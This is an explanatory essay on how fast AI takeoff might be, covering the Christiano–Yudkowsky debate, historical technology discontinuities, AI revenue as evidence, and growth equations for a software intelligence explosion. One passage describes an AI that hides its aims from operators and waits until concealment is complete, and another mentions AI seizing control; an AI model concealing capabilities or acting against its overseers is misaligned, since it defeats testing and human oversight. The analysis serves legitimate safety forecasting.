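# Fast and slow AI takeoff, and whether AI labs can plan on a gradual transition

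## What fast and slow takeoff mean

AI takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as human researchers to AI far more capable than any human. Estimates of its length range from days to decades, and some people doubt it will happen at all. The length matters because leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, mostly plan to make AI safe gradually, by releasing a model, learning from its faults and correcting them in the next one. This approach requires time between models, and a takeoff of a few weeks would leave very little.

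In 1965, before the term "takeoff" was applied to AI, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses people at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called this an intelligence explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the idea concerns a feedback process in the development of technology, which can involve people, AI systems and computing centres. Good's argument therefore doesn't require a program that rewrites its own code.

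The argument over speed took its modern form in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on a blog. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which inventions accumulate over decades or centuries and nobody can point to the day it happened. Yudkowsky thought that once AI was roughly human-like, it would become superintelligent within a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, though he still put the chance of a fast one at about one in three.

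### Start, length and jumps

Someone who asks whether takeoff will be fast may want to know when it will start, how long it will last, or whether AI will improve in sudden leaps along the way. People in the field call forecasts of the starting date "timelines" and progress without large leaps "continuous". Almost any combination of answers is possible.

One combination is a late start and a short takeoff with no leap, as described in a comment under the LessWrong forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Suppose that training ever larger models leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human, but that the final training run needs 10<sup>34</sup> arithmetic operations. Suppose also that the first AI able to transform the economy needs, say, 3 × 10<sup>33</sup>. Both might take a long time to arrive. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein,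 Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that pace, the roughly threefold increase from the first system to the second would take about ten months.

Many people hold roughly the reverse view. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra suspects that many who worry little about AI catastrophe now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) very soon, but expect it to take a very long time to change the world. She also warns that people with the very shortest timelines tend to mean something milder by "AGI" than others do, so they start measuring takeoff from an earlier point, which makes it look longer than it is.

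Speed and continuity are also separate properties, so a smooth takeoff can be over in months. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly above or below its neighbours. Whether AI progress is actually smooth is disputed.

### Four yardsticks

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He chose these categories because the length of a takeoff directly affects what people could do in response. The categories are easy to remember but hard to apply, because a takeoff is measured from "human-level" intelligence to "superintelligence", and people disagree about where both of those lie.

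Christiano proposed a test that an economist could check, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes the test in full. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. The test is therefore whether the world has a period of unprecedented growth before growth becomes explosive.

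AI Impacts, a research group, looked for past cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled before in four times as many years, and found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. Records from those periods are sparse. But the Industrial Revolution is not one of the two cases, so a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the first in about five thousand years.

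A takeoff can pass this test without feeling slow. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, another LessWrong post, works through a simple case in which AI can replace human labour perfectly and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as all humans to producing three times as much. Four years before the start of that year, if human output is held flat, AI produces about 1% as much as humans. The economy then grows by roughly 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in successive years before the year of 100% growth. Output almost exactly doubles over the first four of those years, and ordinary human growth completes the doubling, so the test counts this as a slow takeoff. Yet someone halfway through those four years would have seen only one unusual year, with growth of 7%.

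The test can also err in the other direction, because output reflects only the AI that businesses have put to use. Yudkowsky objected that regulators can keep products such as self-driving cars off the market for years while the technology behind them advances rapidly. If AI improved for three years inside a few laboratories but affected the economy only at the end, world output might go from ordinary growth straight to a one-year doubling. Christiano's test would class that takeoff as fast, even though it took three years.

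A third approach is to measure the time between two explicitly defined levels of AI ability. The researcher Tom Davidson built a model of this kind. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. The length of the takeoff depends heavily on the chosen starting point. It lasts up to four years counted from the 20% mark, but less than one counted from the point where AI can do every job, which is closer to what Bostrom had in mind.

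Different planners will care about different pairs of milestones. One commenter on the LessWrong post about the word "slow" thought the key period was from the first AI useful enough to transform the world to AI that is generally superhuman, but also cared a lot about the period from AI that triples a lab's research labour to AI that makes the best human scientists obsolete. Another singled out the period from when senior officials recognise the technology's significance to when AI systems could seize control if they tried, since governments would have to take any drastic action within it.

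Cotra's own measure of takeoff speed is progress in physical technology. She supposes that in mid-2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the average human pace of the last 20 years, each calendar year will bring in those fields.

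This gives the rival views a common starting point, and the distance between them is very large:

- On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research sets off a feedback loop that produces unfathomably superhuman AI within months. Physical technology barely moves in the meantime. Then the new AI needs only months, weeks or even days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries.
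- On the slow view the same kind of loop exists, but it can't run on software alone. AI has to automate the physical side of its own production as well, so the acceleration is more gradual and its effects show up in the physical world before the fully automated scientist arrives. Even so, the world becomes unrecognisable within a matter of years.
- Most sceptics, Cotra suspects, expect no takeoff. Automated science makes research modestly faster, or just keeps it from slowing down.

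How sudden a takeoff looks also depends on what is measured. On the fast view, AI capabilities would climb quickly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029, while physical technology would barely change at first and then advance very rapidly. Someone who follows AI test scores would therefore date the takeoff differently from a factory manager, and only the factory manager would call it sudden.

### How "slow" came to mean a few years

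"Slow takeoff" has come to mean a shorter period over time. In 2008, gradualists meant decades at least, and in 2014 Bostrom used the term for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. Cotra's slow takeoff is over within years, and Davidson's three-year forecast is an attempt to model what people had been calling slow takeoff. Both would count as moderate in Bostrom's scheme. They are also close to the upper limit of a few years given by Yudkowsky, who argued for a fast takeoff in the 2008 debate.

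The change came largely through Christiano's essay, which used "slow" to describe the shape of the curve. According to the LessWrong post, people then mistook this for a claim about calendar time. The post gives no single figure for how long Christiano's version would last. One commenter remembers it as the Industrial Revolution a hundred times faster, which would be about a year and a half, and another thinks he had five to ten years in mind. A third notes that "slow takeoff" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another.

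A "slow" takeoff can reach superintelligence at an earlier date than a "fast" one. If weak AI already speeds up research, the world changes sooner, and strong AI may well arrive sooner too. A heading in the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano summarizes this as "Slower takeoff means faster progress." A slow takeoff therefore doesn't imply that we have plenty of time.

The most useful suggestion in that discussion is to give the unit, as in "a weeks-long takeoff" or "a years-long takeoff". When shorter terms are handy, it is clearest to use "fast takeoff" for one that lasts days to months and "slow takeoff" for one that lasts years or more, whether or not progress comes in jumps. A three-year takeoff is then slow, although it would be extremely quick by any historical standard.

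### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI), the modern name for Good's loop, is the process that could make a takeoff short. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes its strong sense, in which an AI system designs and creates a better AI system, which does the same, and so on. The British government's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer*, likewise reserves the term for full automation, with no human intervention. Others use it far more loosely. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on skills for robots, applies it to a loop that improves material outside the AI model without changing the model itself.

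AI's role in building the next AI is easier to think of as a spectrum. Near the bottom, a model writes a short program that filters junk out of the next model's training text. People decide what counts as junk, check the program and run the training, but the next model is slightly better because the last one helped. Genewein and colleagues count AI that curates or creates training data as one of the many forms the loop can take, and think it plausibly happens already. Further up, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself on a computer) runs experiments that a researcher has specified. Higher still, agents propose the experiments and hand parts of the work to other agents. At the top, AI designs and trains its own successor unaided. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls that last step "closing the loop" and says the company has not reached it.

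As of late 2026, the leading labs place themselves somewhere in the middle. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that Anthropic's model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have, by March 2028, an automated researcher that can set its own questions (Fortune, 2026).

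The speed of takeoff depends on the kind of improvement AI makes as well as on how much of the work it does. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes up a scale of recursive self-improvement (RSI) that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. In weak RSI, a system gets better within a fixed method, and the gains shrink over time. In strong RSI, the system also gets better at making improvements, so each round can make the next one easier. An AI could write all of a lab's data filters and still achieve only weak RSI. A short takeoff requires the gains from each round to feed the next, and a rising share of AI labour doesn't by itself prove that they do.

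### Why the length matters to a lab

According to Astral Codex Ten, a slow takeoff gives people time to test AI systems slightly below human level, see how they behave and involve governments. In a fast takeoff, researchers have to develop the necessary safety methods beforehand, without trial and error on the systems they are meant for. The AI Security Institute warns that if AI research speeds up, there may not be enough time to measure what a model can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards.

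Some of that work may also speed up if AI does it, but much of it will not. Anthropic points out that even with more intelligence, people can't hold an election earlier than a constitution allows, or learn any sooner what a drug does over decades of use. Countries took decades to build systems for verifying one another's compliance with arms treaties, and an agreement to slow AI down would need something similar. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought expects that people will have to make the resulting decisions much faster than their institutions were designed for.

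Cotra's yardstick can be applied to AI research instead of batteries. Suppose a lab needs six weeks to test a new model for dangerous abilities and decide how to respond. At the old pace, the field makes six weeks of progress in that time. If AI research ran ten times faster, the field would make more than a year's worth, and the lab would be evaluating a model that its own newer systems had long overtaken.

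## Whether progress comes in jumps or along a curve

A smooth takeoff can be short, but jumps would make a takeoff of any length harder to plan for. If AI improves along a curve, a lab can study a system slightly weaker than the dangerous one. After a jump, the last system it tested may be a poor guide to the new one. Google DeepMind bases its safety plan on the assumption that progress will be roughly continuous. People have argued about that assumption since 2008, mostly with evidence from outside AI.

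### Arguments for a jump

Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Animal brains grew for hundreds of millions of years with modest results. Then, within about seven million years of splitting from the ancestors of chimpanzees, the human lineage acquired language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. Astral Codex Ten notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, yet only the second step changed the world. Because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, Yudkowsky infers that a small change to a chimp-like mind can bring a very wide range of new abilities, and that AI researchers might discover a similar change.

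Christiano replied that natural selection favoured chimpanzees for leaving more offspring, never for being good at technology, so an easy improvement in other abilities could go unused for millions of years. AI companies select for usefulness directly and should pick up each easy improvement as it appears. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to have a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from nearly zero to millions overnight, but only because the chief executive had neglected profit for years.

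The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He assigned a 50% probability to the claim that humans would have risen less abruptly if evolution had selected for culture all along, and only 30% to the claim that developers will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement. Part of his doubt comes from how skills are passed on. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill survives for about ten learners on average. At 95%, it survives for about twenty. Culture might therefore become useful quite abruptly as copying improves, whatever evolution selects for.

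Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that developers only need to select for the right thing, not be better optimisers than evolution, and that they clearly do select for useful AI. Ngo himself moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, which seems about right because the argument rests on a single case.

Yudkowsky also thinks that a key idea may be missing. Neither the Wright brothers' aeroplane nor the atomic bomb was just a larger version of an earlier design. If general intelligence depends on a similar discovery, whoever makes it could leap far ahead. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* answers that jumps are rare even though people have invented many simple things, so intelligence would have to be exceptional even among simple inventions to cause one.

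His third argument compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In a chain reaction, each neutron leads on average to *k* neutrons in the next generation, so one neutron becomes *k*<sup>n</sup> after *n* generations. After 10,000 generations, one neutron has become about 22,000 if *k* is 1.001, but almost nothing remains if *k* is 0.999. Yudkowsky expects that an AI system below some similar threshold will find a few improvements to itself and then run out, while one just above it will keep finding more.

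Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree mainly about how much earlier it will come. Yudkowsky suggested a month, or possibly an hour. Astral Codex Ten doubts the comparison between self-improving AI and a nuclear reactor, because a reactor loses neutrons but an AI doesn't lose the improvements it has already made. Any AI that can reliably improve itself is then in some sense above the threshold for a chain reaction, and what matters is how long each round of improvement takes.

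### Arguments for a curve

Hanson compared AI to the Industrial Revolution because inventions build on one another, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. No single inventor or firm industrialised the world, and he expected AI to grow out of many contributions in the same way. Some of his more specific predictions now look wrong. He thought the first human-like AIs would be uploaded human brains. He also believed AI would stay specialised, but Yudkowsky thinks the broad abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, refuted this.

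In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) made a simpler argument that doesn't depend on those details. It is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world. In the 2021 debate, he applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. If one system can become superintelligent in a day, then a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and so would have become superintelligent first.

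Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors, but denies that one with 95% of the technology must have 95% of the effect, or even 10%. For example, there was no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had most of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

His most worrying example for a lab that hopes to learn from weaker systems is an AI that wants to act against its operators. While it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, it has good reason to wait, because they would still catch it, but that reason disappears once it can hide everything. A small improvement in concealment could therefore completely change its behaviour, and the weaker system would have looked harmless in every test.

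The same problem affects measurements of AI progress. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the debate, observed that OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued an existing trend in how well language models predict text. The writer Gwern replied that you can't tell from a prediction score when a model will become useful. Christiano invited his opponents to name any measure they did care about, such as jobs done or money earned, and said he would predict gradual progress on that too.

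### How often technologies jump

In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Katja Grace complained that the debate had changed hardly anyone's mind. Each side could always find another analogy, so she and her colleagues at AI Impacts tried to count cases of sudden progress instead.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to chess programs. The group gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019).

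The researchers measured each advance by how many years early it came. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new record of 800 is 100 years of progress at that rate, made in five years, so it came 95 years early. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years of progress at the old rate, and robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it.

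Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
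- a ceramic superconductor that worked at unusually high temperatures

Nuclear weapons were the most extreme jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT.

At least one such jump occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. But the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat this as a loose upper bound. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere separately found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. One calculation in the discussion of his post assumes that only a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would lower the share to 8%.

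These percentages cover a jump at any time in a technology's recorded history, which sometimes spans centuries. The jump that matters for takeoff is one around the arrival of human-level AI. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, which would imply about a 1% chance of one in a given decade.

Jumps of ten years or more were much more common in features of a product, such as its size (4.6 per trend), than in measures of how well it did its main job (0.3 per trend, none of them large). The *Great Eastern*, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. Since AI companies compete to make AI useful, the lower figure is probably the better guide to AI progress.

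The study included two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and neither had a jump that put it ten or more years ahead of trend. This is weaker evidence for gradualism than it sounds, because the image-recognition data covered only a couple of years and a ten-year threshold is very coarse. The largest jump in chess was about four years ahead of trend, so it did not count, but an AI system that arrived four years early could skip the entire takeoff that many people expect.

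*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) also describes how a smooth trend can cause a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, close to the speed of the fastest ocean liners, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aeroplanes gradually gained speed and range. In 1919 their range reached the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic, and the record speed for crossing it rose about fourfold at once. Someone tracking their range could have predicted this. AI might make a similar jump if it improved steadily at many parts of a job but couldn't finish the job alone until it had mastered the last part.

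Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change of this kind, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a lab that sees one jump should prepare for faster progress afterwards rather than wait for the old trend to resume.

### The predictions since 2021

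Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on, because steady growth looks the same whether or not it ends suddenly. In a later conversation, Yudkowsky said that EfficientZero, a program said to have learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames, would falsify Christiano's view if the result was true. They eventually bet on how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, with Yudkowsky thinking an early win slightly more likely than Christiano did. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, but Astral Codex Ten had said that a win should move people only a little towards Yudkowsky's view.

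Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more clearly about money. Christiano expected AI to attract trillions of dollars in investment, and probably to earn trillions, before anything like superintelligence. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, largely because he expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep AI out of most of the economy.

Christiano later proposed using AI revenue to judge between the two views over time. On the slow view, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. The fast view is vaguer, so he assumed that takeoff could begin at any annual revenue from $10 million to $10 trillion, with equal probability for each of the six factors of ten in that range. Each time AI revenue grows tenfold within the range without a takeoff, the fast view loses a sixth of its original probability. The evidence therefore favours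 the slow view by 3 to 2 at $1 billion, when a third of that probability is gone, and by 3 to 1 at $100 billion, when two-thirds is gone.

AI has now reached that level. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures in Fortune and The Next Web, an annual rate of more than $100 billion. Someone who began with Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff would now put it at about one in seven.

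That calculation depends on a range that Christiano chose for his opponents. Some of them think the decisive kind of AI doesn't exist yet, so their theory implies nothing about how much current AI will earn. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he would be only mildly surprised if AI were a big deal in ten years without AGI, and that he could imagine AI companions becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry. The evidence therefore probably favours Christiano by less than 3 to 1. But this defence of his opponents weakens as revenue grows, because AI that earned tens of trillions of dollars would already have transformed the economy, whatever came next.

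AI revenue has also risen much more steeply than Christiano guessed. He thought that Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, might start below $10 million a year and double annually, which would give at most about $300 million a year by 2026. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

AI has come into wide use and earned large revenue without yet surpassing people at everything. This rules out some versions of a fast takeoff, such as those that begin while the world still treats AI as a curiosity. Bureaucracy hasn't kept AI from earning a great deal, although Yudkowsky did say that if he had to bet on a jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business such as programming tools. A small group with one good idea is also less likely to surprise everyone now. Yudkowsky often cites AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that abruptly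 surpassed earlier Go programs, but Christiano thinks it stood out because a large lab had entered a field where individual programmers had been setting the records. AI as a whole is no longer neglected in that way.

The threshold argument hasn't been refuted, because an AI system could earn $100 billion a year without being able to improve itself unaided, and revenue figures don't show whether an AI is concealing what it can do. Christiano's economic test is also unresolved, because world output hasn't yet doubled in four years. If superintelligence comes within the next few years, there will hardly be time for such a doubling beforehand, and Christiano will have been right that useful AI comes early but wrong that economic growth would reflect it.

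### From jumps to feedback

Suppose that Christiano is right and there are no jumps. He described AI that makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then perhaps doubles its speed again after six months, and again after three. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, progress looks like this:

| Months after AI first doubles research speed | Speed of research | Time to make a year's progress at the original pace |
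|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 6 months |
| 6 | 4 times | 3 months |
| 9 | 8 times | 6½ weeks |
| 10½ | 16 times | 23 days |
| 11¼ | 32 times | 11 days |

The curve is smooth throughout, yet in less than a year the time needed for a year's progress falls from six months to under two weeks. The pattern must eventually break, because otherwise infinitely many doublings would fit into twelve months. It would matter a great deal to a lab whether the pattern broke after one doubling or after five.

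Christiano expected that once AI's output became comparable to that of humans, AI would take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as impactful. He reasoned that AI should overtake human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are, not when it is already thousands of times faster.

Yudkowsky had long wanted to argue about feedback rather than analogies. He once asked whether computer chips would still take a year and a half to double in density if their designers thought a million times faster. The old trend held while human brains designed the chips, so it can't simply be extended to a time when they don't. AI Impacts agrees that such a feedback loop wouldn't strictly be a discontinuity, although it could look much like one to people living through it. It also points out that feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate events.

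Much of the later debate is therefore about the loop itself. Astral Codex Ten, discussing Davidson's model, describes a gradual takeoff that requires no single discovery but whose last stages can still pass very quickly.

How quickly an AI could improve itself depends on whether its ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an immortal man who can edit his own brain. Suppose he needs a year to find his first improvement, which makes him slightly cleverer. The second might take longer, because he has already used the easiest idea, or less time, because he is now better at looking.

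## How AI research can speed up AI research

When a lab hands its research over to AI, the AI being improved also does the research, so each improvement can help produce the next. In economists' standard equation for this kind of research, progress speeds up if a number called *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1.

### Once round the loop

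Suppose a lab has AI that can do all the work of its researchers, and enough chips to run 10,000 copies. The copies look for better software, which here means everything that improves AI apart from more chips, such as algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. They find a method that does the same work with half the computation. The lab can now run 20,000 copies on the same chips, and all of them can look for the next improvement. Instead of running more copies, the lab can use the freed chips to train a more capable model that does better research.

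AI has already sped up AI research in a small way. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, discovered algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Full automation would be a much larger step, because labs can copy AI systems and run them side by side. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and GovAI, a research organisation, estimates in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. GovAI thinks AI systems that improve AI could then compress years of progress into months, though it calls the evidence preliminary.

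A software intelligence explosion is runaway progress driven by better software alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. AI could also improve the chips themselves. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a second feedback loop, in which AI designs better chips, and a third, in which it also automates their production. These loops have longer delays, because manufacturing a new generation of chips or building a factory takes much longer than installing new software in a data centre. Progress through them would probably start more gradually, but could still become very fast, even if the software loop had already levelled off.

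The loops also differ in who would benefit. A software explosion could happen inside one company that already has the chips, so it would probably concentrate power in that company or in one country. Chip production involves many countries and industries, which would spread the gains more widely. The software loop matters most for a takeoff of weeks or months because it is the only one that doesn't require building factories.

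### The growth equation

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *S* be the level of software, measured by how much research AI can do on a fixed set of chips, and let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

(d*S*/d*t*) / *S* = *k* · *R*<sup>λ</sup> · *S*<sup>−β</sup>

The left side is the growth rate of software, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ reflects how much extra effort helps at any given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β reflects how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software halves the growth rate that the same effort can produce.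 The returns to research are *r* = λ/β.

While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as labs can hire. Once AI does it, *R* rises in proportion to *S*, because better software means more or better AI researchers. Replacing *R* with *cS*, where *c* is another constant, gives

(d*S*/d*t*) / *S* = *k* · *c*<sup>λ</sup> · *S*<sup>λ−β</sup>

If λ is larger than β, so that *r* is above 1, the exponent of *S* is positive and the percentage growth rate of software rises as software improves. If *r* is below 1, the exponent is negative and the growth rate falls. If *r* is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

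The reason is easiest to see when λ is 1. Doubling the software then doubles the number of AI researchers. If *r* is 2, the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as much research as the last, so twice as many researchers finish it sooner. If *r* is 0.7, it takes about 2.7 times as much, so they need longer.

Each doubling of software takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before, or 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long when λ is 1. Suppose the first doubling takes two months:

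| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | under 3 days | 6.6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3 weeks | 12.6 months |
| 1 | the same | 2 months | 20 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 29 months | 107 months |

Ten doublings of software, about a thousandfold increase, take less than seven months if *r* is 2 and almost nine years if it is 0.7. The time differs much less between an *r* of 1.2 and an *r* of 1, so an *r* slightly above the threshold doesn't imply a takeoff of a few weeks.

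The example also uses a high value of λ. A lower value keeps progress closer to a steady pace, whatever *r* is. If λ is 0.3 and *r* is 2, for example, each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, instead of 0.71 times.

### What the equation leaves out

For any *r* above 1, the equation leads to infinite software in a finite time. In the example with *r* at 2, that happens after 6.8 months. Real software must have some limit, because no program could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. The equation has no such limit, so it can't show how far an explosion would go.

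It also treats research as thinking alone, although researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu show that if extra thinking can't make up for a shortage of computing power, software progress can become explosive only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves, a condition they consider fairly implausible.

Ho and Whitfill's Epoch AI post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* adds that the equation puts no firm limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. With enough researchers, the equation would allow unlimited progress in five minutes. In reality, even a million brilliant researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to come before others.

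It is also hard to count better AI as more AI, because nobody has much data on how to convert intelligence into numbers of researchers. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's weak 2019 model, would probably achieve very little, while a few researchers far cleverer than any human might make discoveries that no number of ordinary researchers could. Jones also wrote his equation for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply research effort many times over within a few years, which is much faster growth than economists have ever observed.

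Finally, *r* determines only how the speed changes. The equation doesn't give the starting speed, so the two months in the example were an assumption.

### Estimates of *r*

*r* is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, so researchers can estimate it from past progress. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), the survey of methods behind Epoch AI's figures, describes one simple method: divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input. If software doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, *r* is 1.5. For the whole American economy, economists have found an *r* of about 0.32, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. Most research is therefore far below the threshold, but software comes much closer.

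The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers test every proposed change and record how much it improves the program's rating. Epoch AI converted those gains into equivalent amounts of extra computing time and measured effort by the number of tests. It estimated *r* at 0.83, slightly below the threshold, but with a standard error of 0.15 the true value could be above it.

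Epoch AI also studied image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. Its median estimates were above 1 in all four, but each relies on a single average rate of progress and a count of the people publishing on the subject, so none is statistically distinguishable from 1. Some also measure the wrong quantity. The image-recognition estimate, for example, reflects how efficiently people can train a model, but the equation requires a measure of how efficiently they can run one.

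Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew heavily on these figures in March 2025, when they argued that a software intelligence explosion was plausible. In a follow-up for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, began with Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition and adjusted it five times:

| Step | *r* after the step |
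|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Labs also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers on which to find easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Each of these steps changes *r* by more than 0.2, the gap between the final figure and the threshold. For the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden multiplied by 2, a compromise between about 1.7 from experiments with small AI models and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would have given a final figure of about 1.0, and using 2.5 would have given about 1.5. They allow for a threefold error in either direction, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and about a 60% chance that progress at first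 accelerates.

Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for language models directly. When they measured effort by the number of published papers, their central estimate and entire 90% range were above 1. But that count leaves out ideas from elsewhere, such as techniques taken from image recognition.

Another estimate of *r* measures effort at a single lab, OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Meanwhile, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability fell about threefold a year. Giving computing power two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third puts *r* at about 0.96. The true figure may be higher, because OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly.

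These estimates fall if AI labour multiplies but computing power doesn't. Under a standard economic assumption, Ho and Whitfill calculate that *r* would fall by two-thirds, which puts all their estimates below 1. Davidson and Houlden cut it by only a quarter, because they think the most important experiments need about as much computing power as the largest training runs. Those runs have grown along with labs' computing power, so labs have made their past progress without being able to do more such experiments. With a two-thirds cut instead, Davidson and Houlden's median would be about 0.5 rather than 1.2.

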